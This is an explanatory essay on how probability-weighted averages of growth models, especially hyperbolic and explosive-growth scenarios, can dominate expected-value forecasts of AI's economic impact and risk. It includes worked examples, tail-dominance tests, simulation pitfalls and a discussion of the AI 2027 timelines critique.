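# When an Unlikely Explosive-Growth Model Dominates Expected-Value Estimates of AI's Impact and Risk

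## Growth models and how their forecasts are averaged

Growth models are equations that describe how an economy's output changes over time, and researchers use them to forecast what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do to the world economy. Nobody knows which model is right, so forecasters often take several, give each a probability and average the results, weighted by those probabilities. That average can depend almost entirely on the least likely model. Suppose two forecasters both think the world economy will probably grow by 3% a year for the next 25 years, which would make it 2.1 times as large as today, but accept that it could grow by 30% a year, which would make it 706 times as large. One gives the faster growth a probability of 0.1%, which makes the average outcome an economy 2.8 times today's size. The other gives it 4%, which raises the average to 30 times today's size.

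The same problem arises in estimates of risk. An analyst who values a safety measure by the future output it would protect multiplies by one of these averages. The measure is then ten times as valuable using the second forecaster's numbers as it is using the first's.

Explosive growth here means economic growth of roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times faster than in recent decades. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the 30% threshold. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) used it too, but counted only growth beyond the previous peak, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely, compared it with past gains. Income per person in the United States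 is now about 100 times the level at which people starve. By Jones's rounded figures, 25 years of 30% growth would multiply income by another 1,000, ten times the gain of all human history so far.

### Three growth curves

Write y for output, y0 for output at the start and t for time in years. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, g, for ever:

dy/dt = g·y, so that y = y0·e^(g·t)

The doubling time stays the same as well. At 3% a year it is about 23 years.

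Logistic growth starts out much like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling, K:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

When output is small compared with the ceiling K, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows at a rate close to r. The growth rate falls to half of r at half the ceiling and to zero at the ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the logistic equation as the exponential equation minus a term that starts very small and eventually dominates.

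In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises as output rises, and it rises so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the blow-up date:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b), with b greater than zero

Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is a·y^b. If b is 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. The equation is easiest to solve by following y^(−b) instead of y, because y^(−b) falls in a straight line, by a·b every year. The solution is therefore

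y = (y0^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

Output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which takes y0^(−b)/(a·b) years. Since the starting growth rate g equals a·y0^b, this time equals 1/(b·g). With g = 3% and b = 0.5, output becomes infinite after 1/0.015, or about 67 years.

The curve in this example doubles infinitely many times in 67 years because each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before it. The first takes 19.5 years and the second 13.8, and the times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Growth looks fairly ordinary for most of the 67 years and does not reach 30% until year 60.

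The table shows output under each curve. Each curve starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 3%. The hyperbolic curve uses b = 0.5, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Years from now | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 66 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |

After ten years the highest figure is only about 3% above the lowest. With normal recessions in the data, a decade would hardly be enough to distinguish the curves, so forecasters who have seen the same data can still disagree about which one to believe.

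Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Ord shows that the two are easy to confuse, because the equation economists usually choose, with output raised to a fixed power, makes every superexponential curve blow up, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. But if dy/dt = y·log(y), output eventually overtakes every exponential curve and is still finite at every date. To test for a blow-up date, Ord adds up the time that each small gain in y takes as y rises without limit. The curve has a blow-up date only if the total is finite. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field believes output would actually become infinite. Researchers who use hyperbolic models generally expect them to fail before the blow-up date.

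### The feedback loop behind accelerating growth

The economic case for rising growth rates starts from a feedback loop in which output funds workers, machines and research, which in turn raise output. Adding machines alone cannot sustain this loop, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. New ideas help sustain it because a design, unlike a machine, can be used in many factories at once. Doubling the world's factories and workers doubles output even without new ideas, so improving designs as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

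*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a small numerical example of the feedback loop. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is then four times as large, so each stock grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Because all four have tripled, output rises ninefold (three times three), from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

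Roodman's example assumes that research stays as productive as before, but economists have good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu include this effect in their model. Output is Y = A·K^β, where A is productivity and K is capital, including the computers that run AI workers. Productivity grows at a rate proportional to A^(−φ)·I^λ, where I is investment in research. A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra research spending helps more. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. They use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the United States, so growth is hyperbolic if β is above 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubled output, β would be 1. On these estimates, growth is slower because ideas get harder to find, but it is still hyperbolic, provided that capital can do the work that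 people do now.

For most of history, the loop worked through population growth. More output meant more food, which supported a larger population, which had more ideas. Davidson cites a test of this by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their technology ranking in 1500 exactly matched their population ranking in 10,000 BCE. The sample is small, and Davidson notes other possible explanations, such as Eurasia's better supply of plants and animals to domesticate.

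Around 1880, families in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Higher output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer led to a larger population that could supply more researchers. Growth in income per person at the economic frontier stopped accelerating and has stayed near 2% a year since about 1900.

If AI could replace human labour, labour would grow with output again. An economy could spend output on building more AI workers, much as more food once led to more people, and those workers would produce both goods and ideas. Davidson's argument depends on AI speeding up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in production as well as research, because a few essential tasks that still need people could limit the gains from automating the rest.

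Explosive growth can happen without the ideas part of the loop. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and let the economy invest only in machines and AI workers. Based on hardware prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job at about $15,000. At that cost, the model economy grows by 30% a year or more if it saves at least 20% of its output, a savings rate that Western countries have reached in the past. Growth in this model is exponential, with a constant rate and no blow-up date.

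### Three forecasts, from 1960 to 2021

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot published the best-known hyperbolic forecast in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted the curve to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, a *Newsweek* article published that day, traced the exact date to a joke about von Foerster's birthday, which fell on 13 November. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

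The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner later got the same year from the blow-up formula. With b = 1, the blow-up comes 1/g years after the start. Von Hoerner used a world population of 3.73 billion in 1972 and a fitted growth rate that works out to about 1.9% a year, which puts the blow-up 54 years later, in 2026.

World population followed the 1960 curve fairly well for three decades and began to fall away from it around 1993, according to a historian whom Gibbs interviewed. When the date arrived, population was a little over 8 billion. The curve had no term for people choosing to have fewer children, a change that had already weakened the feedback loop in rich countries.

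In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, modeled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than population. The data ran from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation so that it generated a spread of possible histories instead of a single curve. In the best fit, b was 0.55 and the median blow-up date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Most of the data points fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, a close fit for 12,000 years of rough estimates.

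The fit was poorer for the past two centuries. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier data implied, and more slowly since 1990. By the blow-up formula with b = 0.55, a blow-up 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but world output had grown by less than 4% a year since 2000. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, but concluded that the world economy is less stable than steady-growth models imply and might soar or collapse.

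Davidson considered two conflicting records. Income per person at the frontier had grown steadily for about 150 years, while growth in world output had accelerated over 10,000 years. Davidson thought both could be explained if the feedback loop had driven the acceleration and falling birth rates had ended it. In that case, Roodman's model did not fit the period after 1900, but advanced AI could make it fit again. Without such AI, Davidson expected growth to slow, because a population that grows more slowly supplies fewer new researchers. Based on the two records alone, Davidson gave some weight to each, favoring steady growth for the near future and explosive growth for distant dates. Davidson's final estimate of the probability of explosive growth by 2100 was above 10%.

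### Combining models into one forecast

A model weight is the probability a forecaster gives to a model being right, and the weights of all the models add up to 100%. Weights account for uncertainty about which model is right, which a single model's forecast leaves out. Roodman's range of 16 years either way reflects the randomness of history and imprecise estimates but, as Roodman noted, not the chance that the model has the wrong structure. Anyone who treats 2031 to 2063 as a complete forecast of the blow-up date is in effect giving that model a weight of 100%.

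A mixture forecast is a single probability distribution made by combining several models according to their weights. A forecaster can produce it by simulation, picking a model at random with chances equal to the weights, drawing one outcome from that model, and repeating this many thousands of times. In the mixture, the probability that output ends up below any given level is the weighted average of the probabilities under the separate models. In the opening example each model had only one outcome, so the second forecaster's mixture is a 96% chance that the economy grows 2.1-fold and a 4% chance that it grows 706-fold.

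The expected value, or mean, is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.96 × 2.1 + 0.04 × 706, or about 30. Neither model has an outcome near 30, so the mean, though calculated correctly, is a poor description of what the forecaster thinks will happen.

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. Both forecasters have a median of 2.1 because both give ordinary growth far more than half the probability. The second forecaster's 95% quantile is also 2.1, but the 97% quantile is 706. The result depends only on the ordinary-growth model if the chosen percentage is below 96%, and only on the explosive model if it is above.

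The forecast depends on whether the forecaster averages growth rates or final outcomes. Averaging the growth rates first gives 0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 4.1% a year, and an economy 2.7 times as large after 25 years. Averaging the final outcomes gives an economy 30 times as large, which is the expected value of output. Averaging the rates first understates this value because compounding makes the 30% path contribute far more to average output than to the average growth rate. With a hyperbolic model whose blow-up date fell within the 25 years, the expected value would not be finite.

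All these figures measure the size of the economy. Expected utility instead averages how good the outcomes are, and it gives a different answer if extra output matters less to people who are already rich. One simple scale counts every doubling of output as equally good, so a 2.1-fold increase is worth 1.1 doublings and a 706-fold increase is worth 9.5. The second forecaster's expected utility is then 0.96 × 1.1 + 0.04 × 9.5, or about 1.4 doublings, compared with 1.1 for the first, although the second forecaster's expected output is more than ten times as large.

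## Finding out whether one model controls the expected value

A forecaster with two models that each predict a single outcome can easily see how much each contributes to the mean. With more models, or with models that each produce a range of outcomes, the forecaster has to calculate the contributions. The table shows an invented example with three models of the world economy over the next 25 years, where output today is 1.

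| Growth rate | Model weight | Output after 25 years | Weight × output | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 1.64 | 1.23 | 5% |
| 4% | 22% | 2.67 | 0.59 | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 706 | 21.2 | 92% |
| All three | 100% | | 23.0 | 100% |

This forecaster's expected output is 23.0 times today's, while the median is 1.64 times. The mean is so much higher because the model with a 2% probability contributes more than half of it. The forecaster is 97% sure that output will be less than three times today's.

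### Four tests on the mean

The quickest test is to split the mean by model, as the last column of the table does. If one model supplies most of the mean, the forecaster should then split that model too. Suppose the explosive model's growth rate is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, instead of certain to be 30%. Its average growth rate is unchanged, but the mean of the whole mixture rises from 23 to 71. The 40% case supplies 95% of the new mean, despite having a weight of only 1.5%. So saying that "the explosive model" controls the answer may be too vague, because the answer depends on the fastest version of that model.

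The forecaster can drop each model in turn and recompute the mean, but has to decide where the dropped model's weight goes. Sharing it among the remaining models in proportion to their weights gives a mean of 1.87 without the 30% model, 28.7 without the 4% model and 87 without the 2% model. The last figure exaggerates the 2% model's importance, because the mean rises only because the explosive model's weight goes from 3% to 12%. Giving the dropped weight to the model with the nearest growth rate is better. The mean is then 23.8 without the 2% model, 22.8 without the 4% model and 1.9 without the 30% model.

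Forecasts with a continuous range of outcomes have no separate models to drop, but Nordhaus (2010) describes a similar test in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, using the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners first ignore any earthquake with a chance below 1% a year and work out how far buildings should stand from the fault, perhaps 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, they can ignore the tail. If it changes substantially but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls the result weak tail dominance. In strong tail dominance, the distance keeps growing, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and beyond, so there is no best distance.

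In the three-model example, ignoring every outcome with a probability below 5% gives a mean of 1.87. Lowering the cutoff to 1% raises the mean to 23.0, and lowering it further changes nothing, so this is weak tail dominance. Strong tail dominance includes cases where the mean does not exist, as in a model with a blow-up date inside the forecast period.

**Vary the weight.** The break-even weight is the weight at which a stated result changes, here the explosive model supplying half the mean. Write M for output under the explosive model and m for the average output under the other two. The explosive model supplies half the mean when w·M = (1 − w)·m, so

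w = m/(M + m) = 1.87/(706 + 1.87), or about 0.265%

That is roughly 1 chance in 380. If the explosive model's probability is any higher, the mean depends mostly on that model.

| Weight of the 30% model | Mean output | Share from the 30% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 27% |
| 1% | 8.9 | 79% |
| 3% | 23 | 92% |
| 10% | 72 | 98% |

Each extra percentage point of weight adds about 7 to the mean. A forecaster who says 3% but would have been as comfortable saying 2% or 4% has a mean somewhere between 16 and 30, so quoting it as 23.0 overstates its precision.

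One test is to vary the horizon. With the weights fixed at 75%, 22% and 3%, the explosive model supplies 9% of the mean after 5 years, 25% after 10, 52% after 15 and 78% after 20. By year 50 it supplies more than 99.9%, and the break-even weight has fallen to about 1 in 135,000. Two analysts with the same models and weights can therefore disagree about whether the explosive model matters only because one looks 10 years ahead and the other 50. The 50-year figure assumes that 30% growth continues until the economy is about 500,000 times its present size.

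### Why the fastest model takes over

The growing share is a general feature of compound growth. Let model i have weight p_i and a continuous growth rate g_i, so that its output after T years is e^(g_i·T). Its share of the mean is

s_i = p_i·e^(g_i·T) / Σ p_k·e^(g_k·T)

where the sum runs over all the models. Let model 1 be the fastest. For any other model j, dividing one share by the other gives

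s_j/s_1 = (p_j/p_1)·e^(−(g_1 − g_j)·T)

Since g_1 is greater than g_j for every other model j, this ratio shrinks towards zero as T grows. The fastest model's share therefore goes to 1 for any positive weight p_1.

Giving the explosive model a smaller weight only delays the point at which it dominates the mean, and not by much. If the 2% and 30% models are the only two, and the faster one has a weight of 3%, they contribute equally to the mean after about 14 years. Dividing that weight by ten adds about nine and a half years. Even with a weight of one in a million, the explosive model supplies half the mean by year 57.

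Economists met the same mathematics in a different problem, that of how to value benefits that arrive centuries from now. They convert a future benefit into its value today by shrinking it at a yearly percentage, the discount rate, but nobody knows what the right rate will be. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, gave each possible rate r_j a probability p_j. A dollar t years from now is worth e^(−r_j·t) today if the rate stays at r_j, and Weitzman called this amount the discount factor. Weitzman argued that analysts should average the discount factors rather than the rates. The effective rate is then a weighted average of the possible rates, in which each has the weight

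w_j = p_j·e^(−r_j·t) / Σ p_k·e^(−r_k·t)

This is the share formula above with a minus sign in front of the rate, so the scenario with the lowest rate comes to dominate the average. Suppose rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely. Discounting at the average rate of 4% makes a dollar 100 years from now worth 1.8 cents today, while averaging the two discount factors makes it worth 18 cents. Almost all of the 18 cents comes from the 1% scenario.

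The scenarios in such an average can also be people's opinions. In 2001 Weitzman applied the method to the discount rates that 2,160 economists thought appropriate. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) points out that the spread in their answers can reflect differences in taste instead of uncertainty about the right rate. Averaging survey forecasts of output raises a similar concern. If 75 experts out of 100 expect 2% growth, 22 expect 4% and 3 expect 30%, three people account for 92% of the average output forecast, so calling it the group's view would be misleading.

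The fastest model's dominance depends on compounding. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) replaces Weitzman's exponential discounting with a discount factor that shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t. (The "hyperbolic" in the title is unrelated to hyperbolic growth.) The effective rate in the distant future is then the harmonic mean of the scenarios' rates, so every scenario still contributes to it. Growth without compounding behaves similarly. If the three models added 2%, 4% and 30% of today's output each year, instead of a percentage of a growing total, the mean after 25 years would be 1.8, and the fastest model's share would never rise above 27%.

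Expected output also depends on whether the growth rate is permanent. In *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, Gollier (2009) found that Weitzman's conclusion holds when changes in the return on capital persist, but that the effective discount rate is the same at every horizon when each year's return is independent of the last. The three-model example assumes that whichever model is right stays right for all 25 years. If a new growth rate were instead drawn at random each year, with the same chances of 2%, 4% and 30%, expected output after 25 years would be 2.2 instead of 23. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the explosive model describes a lasting change in how the economy works or an occasional very good year.

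### Averaging rates, logs, levels or dates

The expected value is the average of the three models' levels of output. As in the two-model example, averaging their growth rates instead gives a much lower figure. Averaging the logarithms of output also gives a low figure.

| Quantity averaged | Output after 25 years | Share of the average from the 30% model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | 2.24 (3.3% a year) | 27% |
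| Logarithms of output | 2.19 | 25% |
| Levels of output | 23.0 | 92% |

Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean. Every doubling counts equally in this mean, so the explosive outcome has far less weight. The geometric mean reasonably describes a typical proportional change, but multiplying it by the size of an investment does not give the expected return.

Averaging dates instead of output levels reverses the ranking of the models by their contribution to the average. Suppose we want to know when output will reach ten times today's level. The 2% model gives 116 years, the 4% model 59 years and the 30% model about 9 years. The weighted average is 100 years, of which the 2% model supplies 87% and the explosive model less than 1%. Yet average output across the same models reaches ten times today's level in year 22.

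Slow models control the average date at which output reaches a target in the same way that fast models control the average level of output. Moving three percentage points of weight from the 2% model to one with 0.1% annual growth raises the average date from 100 to 166 years, but lowers mean output after 25 years by less than 0.1%. If progress stalls completely in one model before output reaches the target, any positive weight on that model makes the average date infinite. The average arrival date for an AI capability is also infinite whenever the forecaster thinks the capability might never arrive.

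A similar reversal occurs in discounting. Weitzman averaged the present values of a future benefit, which favors the lowest rate. Gollier later carried today's cost forward at each possible rate and averaged the future values, which favors the highest. Gollier's calculation has the same form as averaging levels of output. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the contradiction by adjusting each scenario's probability for how much an extra unit of consumption is worth in it. Both methods then give the same discount rate, which falls towards the lowest possible one. In growth forecasts, an average of output levels counts an extra unit of output equally in an economy 1.64 times today's size and in one 706 times today's size. Whether that is appropriate depends on how much utility the extra unit adds in each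 economy.

The choice of average can also change an estimate of AI risk by a factor of more than ten. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, surveyed 42 people about six steps that would together lead to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. Respondents gave the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the six average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The essay also ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%.

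Both figures are calculated correctly. If a single answer is 10%, the product can't exceed 10%, because no other answer can be higher than 100%. About half the simulations therefore had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more, and the simple mean depends heavily on this small group. The essay uses 1.6% as its headline estimate, although it acknowledges that people could argue about whether this gives fair betting odds.

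For a decision that depends on how likely a catastrophe is, the simple mean is the right average. If an analyst thinks two models are equally likely, and one gives a risk of 20% and the other 0.002%, the probability of a catastrophe is 10%. The geometric mean is 0.2%, and an insurer who used it to set prices would expect to pay out 50 times as often as they had priced for. The simulations show that the 18.7% comes mostly from a minority of combinations, but they assume that someone's answer on one step gives no information about the right answer on another. The essay warns that the method is very sensitive to this assumption.

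### When a simulation misses the model

Forecasters who compute a mixture by random simulation may never draw the unlikely model. If the model has a weight of 0.1%, a single draw has a 0.999 chance of missing it, and 1,000 draws have a 0.999^1000 chance, or 37%, of all missing it. There is another 37% chance of drawing it exactly once and a 26% chance of drawing it twice or more.

Suppose the explosive model in the three-model example had a weight of 0.1%. Over 50 years, the true mean would be about 502. A simulation that never drew the explosive model would give a mean of 3.7, one that drew it once would give 502, and one that drew it twice would give about 1,000. The usual error estimate would not reveal that the model had been missed, because it uses only the spread among the outcomes drawn. The simulation that never drew the model would have a standard error of about 0.06.

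According to *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on simulation methods by the statistician Owen (2018), a simulation needs about 100/ε draws to estimate the probability ε of a rare event with a typical error of 10% of ε. That is 100,000 draws for a probability of 0.1%, and 100 billion for one in a billion. Much the same rule applies to a mean that comes almost entirely from one unlikely model, provided that the model has a single outcome. If its outcomes vary widely, the simulation needs more draws.

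Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* to compare charitable projects. The tool uses 150,000 random samples for each estimate. When its developers allowed for a long future, the expected value of projects to reduce the risk of human extinction switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilised only after billions of samples. A user who ran the tool once could have concluded that such a project was excellent or harmful, depending on the result.

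The simplest remedy is for the forecaster to run each model separately, instead of choosing one at random, and combine their means using the weights. In the three-model example, where each model has one outcome, this takes three calculations and has no sampling error. For models with a spread of outcomes, Owen recommends fixing in advance the number of draws from each component of a mixture. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and Haugh (2017) describes it in *Further Variance Reduction Methods* as particularly powerful when combined with importance sampling.

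Importance sampling means drawing the important outcomes more often than their probability warrants, then weighting the results to correct for this. A forecaster could draw the 0.1% model half the time, multiply each of its outcomes by 0.1/50, and multiply each outcome of the other models by 99.9/50. The average is still correct, and it no longer depends on a few chance draws of the 0.1% model. The forecaster can also use this method within a model by drawing its fastest growth rates more often.

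Oversampling the wrong inputs can make an estimate less reliable. Owen's example estimates the chance that a ten-task software project, which takes 18 days on average, will take more than 70. Ordinary simulation produced such a delay twice in 10,000 runs, which suggests a probability about six times too high. Owen first made every task four times as long and weighted the runs to correct for it, but one run out of 10,000 then carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that mainly determined the finishing date, and using 200,000 runs, gave a reliable answer of about 3 in 100,000. Forecasters can check for the same fault by looking at how much of their estimate comes from the single largest draw.

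These methods make the computed mean match the assumptions, so any remaining disagreements are about the assumptions rather than the random numbers. None of them can correct a bad model weight or add a model the forecaster left out.

### Comparing what each act would change

A model can control the expected size of the economy without affecting which action is best. In Nordhaus's example, the worst asteroid impacts might account for almost all the expected harm from asteroids. But if no policy could prevent those impacts, the harm from them is the same under every policy and doesn't affect which one is best.

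The number to calculate for a decision is therefore the expected gain from an act, compared with not taking it:

expected gain = Σ p_i·(y_i with the act − y_i without it)

where y_i is the outcome under model i. An explosive model matters to this sum only if the act changes something in the world that the model describes.

Suppose a catastrophe would reduce output to zero, and the three-model figures show output in 25 years without one. An analyst compares three safety measures, valuing each, for simplicity, by the expected output it would protect. Measure A lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point under every model. Measure B lowers it by two points under the 2% and 4% models but does nothing under the 30% model, perhaps because it takes too long to set up. Measure C lowers it by two points under every model.

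| Measure | Gain from the 2% and 4% models | Gain from the 30% model | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.018 | 0.212 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.036 | 0.423 | 0.460 |

The explosive model accounts for 92% of the gain from both A and C, but it doesn't affect the choice between them, because C's gain is twice A's under every model. If A and C cost the same, the analyst can choose C without settling how likely explosive growth is.

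The choice between A and B does depend on the explosive model. A is better only if that model supplies more than half of mean output, which happens when its weight is above the break-even value found earlier, about 0.265%. An analyst who is sure the probability of explosive growth is above 1% can therefore choose A without deciding whether it is closer to 1% or 10%.

The size of the gain matters when deciding whether to pay for a measure at all. If measure A cost 0.05, or 5% of today's annual output, it would be worth buying with the explosive model included, because the gain would be 0.230. Without that model, the gain would be 0.019, less than half the cost.

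The analyst also has to check the direction of each act's effect under the dominant model. Rethink Priorities assumed that the uncertain quantities in its tool were independent of one another. It found that projects to reduce extinction risk might have hugely negative expected value if they were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space. In the three-model example, measure B looks harmless because it has no effect under the 30% model. If it raised the chance of catastrophe under that model by 0.17 percentage points, that would cancel its whole expected gain.

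## When the expected value is infinite

When the mean is finite, even if it is enormous, it depends on the weight given to explosive growth. If a forecaster gives 30% growth a weight of 3%, as in the three-model example, expected output after 50 years is about 15,000 times today's. Halving the weight roughly halves the mean, and cutting it to 1 in a million brings the mean down to about 4. If one model's expected output is infinite, the overall mean is infinite whether that model has a weight of 3% or 1 in a trillion. The sum that defines the mean passes every finite number as the forecaster includes more extreme outcomes, so strictly speaking the mean does not exist.

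The cutoff test that Nordhaus applied to earthquakes separates the two cases. The mean of 15,000 is a case of weak tail dominance, since it stops changing once the cutoff is below 3%. An infinite mean is a case of strong tail dominance, because it never settles. (Nordhaus's term for a problem in which the cutoff makes little or no difference is tail irrelevance.)

A growth forecast can have an infinite mean if one of its possible growth curves reaches infinity at a finite date. The mean can also be infinite when every curve stays finite, if the forecaster is unsure how widely growth rates vary.

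### Curves with a blow-up date

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity 1/(b·g) years from the start. If the forecast runs past that date, giving the curve any positive weight makes the expected value infinite. Roodman's model has a median blow-up date of 2047, so a forecaster who gives it a weight of 1 in a million has an infinite expected value for world output in 2050, whatever the other models predict.

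Uncertainty about the blow-up date can make the mean infinite even sooner. The curve with b = 0.5 and a starting growth rate of 3% blows up after 67 years. If the starting rate is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 4%, the blow-up could fall anywhere from year 50 to year 100.

| Years from now | Median output | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 45 | 9.5 | 18 |
| 49 | 14 | 98 |
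| 49.9 | 16 | 998 |
| 50 | 16 | infinite |

The mean is infinite at year 50, even though the chance that output has already blown up is zero (output blows up that early only if the starting rate is exactly 4%). We can see why by grouping the possible blow-up dates by how long after the forecast date they fall: 6 to 12 months, 3 to 6 months, 6 weeks to 3 months, and so on. Each group covers half as much time as the one before, so it is about half as likely. But output is proportional to u^(−1/b), where u is the time left until the blow-up, so halving the time left multiplies output by 2^(1/b).

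If b is 0.5, output quadruples from one group to the next, and each group adds twice as much to the mean as the last. If b is 1, output doubles and each group adds the same amount, so the total is still infinite because there are infinitely many groups. The contributions shrink only if b is greater than 1. With b = 2 and the same range of starting rates, the earliest blow-up comes after 12.5 years, and mean output at that moment is only 2.8.

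The year-50 forecast fails the cutoff test badly. Its mean is 400 if we ignore the fastest 1% of starting rates, 4,000 if we ignore the fastest 0.1%, and 40,000 if we ignore the fastest 0.01%. A forecaster can't avoid the problem by discarding the simulated histories that blow up before the forecast date and averaging the rest. If b is 0.55, as in Roodman's best fit, the histories that blow up shortly after that date still make the mean infinite.

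### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a curve with a blow-up date in *AI 2027*, its widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group was forecasting when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, which the evaluation group METR had measured. An AI's 80% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes. One thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another thought 10 years.

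In the version they called superexponential, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, wrote this out as an equation:

H = H0·(1 − α·t/T0)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

Here H0 is the starting horizon, T0 is the first doubling time and α is the 10% reduction. The exponent is about −6.6, so this is a hyperbolic curve with b of about 0.15. It reaches infinity after T0/α, or 45 months. When titotal used the formula to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

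The blow-up date does not depend on the starting horizon, which titotal thought was strange for a forecast. A Reddit user reset the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The forecasters had also fixed α at 10%, with no range of uncertainty, although the blow-up date depends on it. And the data could not show that this was the right curve, because titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

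According to titotal, each forecaster gave the superexponential curve a weight of roughly 40%. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) puts it at 45%. The group conceded that its reasoning for the curve had been underdeveloped, but said the weight should have been higher. It argued that an infinite time horizon makes sense because the measure compares AI with people, so an AI that does better than people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. On the 15 nanoseconds, the group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how fast the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is.

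The argument about infinite horizons is reasonable for this measure, but it would not justify infinite economic output, which no definition allows. The infinity also distorted this forecast less than it would distort a forecast of output, because the group was forecasting a date. A curve that reaches infinity after 45 months crosses every threshold within 45 months, so the arrival date is always finite. The choice of threshold, however, matters much less on such a curve. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, and ignoring any speed-up of research by AI, raising the threshold from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the superhuman coder by about 8 months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time stayed constant at 4.5 months.

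Correcting a bug that titotal found in the code for how AI speeds up research moved the median arrival date nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic and from the group itself, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. For its next model, the group kept the same type of curve but raised the median ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's from 0.9 to 0.92. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, that small change moves the blow-up from 45 months to 56. One of the forecasters had also estimated this ratio from personal experience of coding projects. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 0.93, while comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. These ratios would put the blow-up at 64 months and 15 months respectively.

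By August 2026 the group no longer relied on time horizons alone, partly because disagreement over the superexponential trend can lead to vastly different predictions (AI Futures Project, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The new forecast is a weighted mixture of three methods, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The uplift method has the most weight. A simple version of it assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. One forecaster's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace a company's programmers. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

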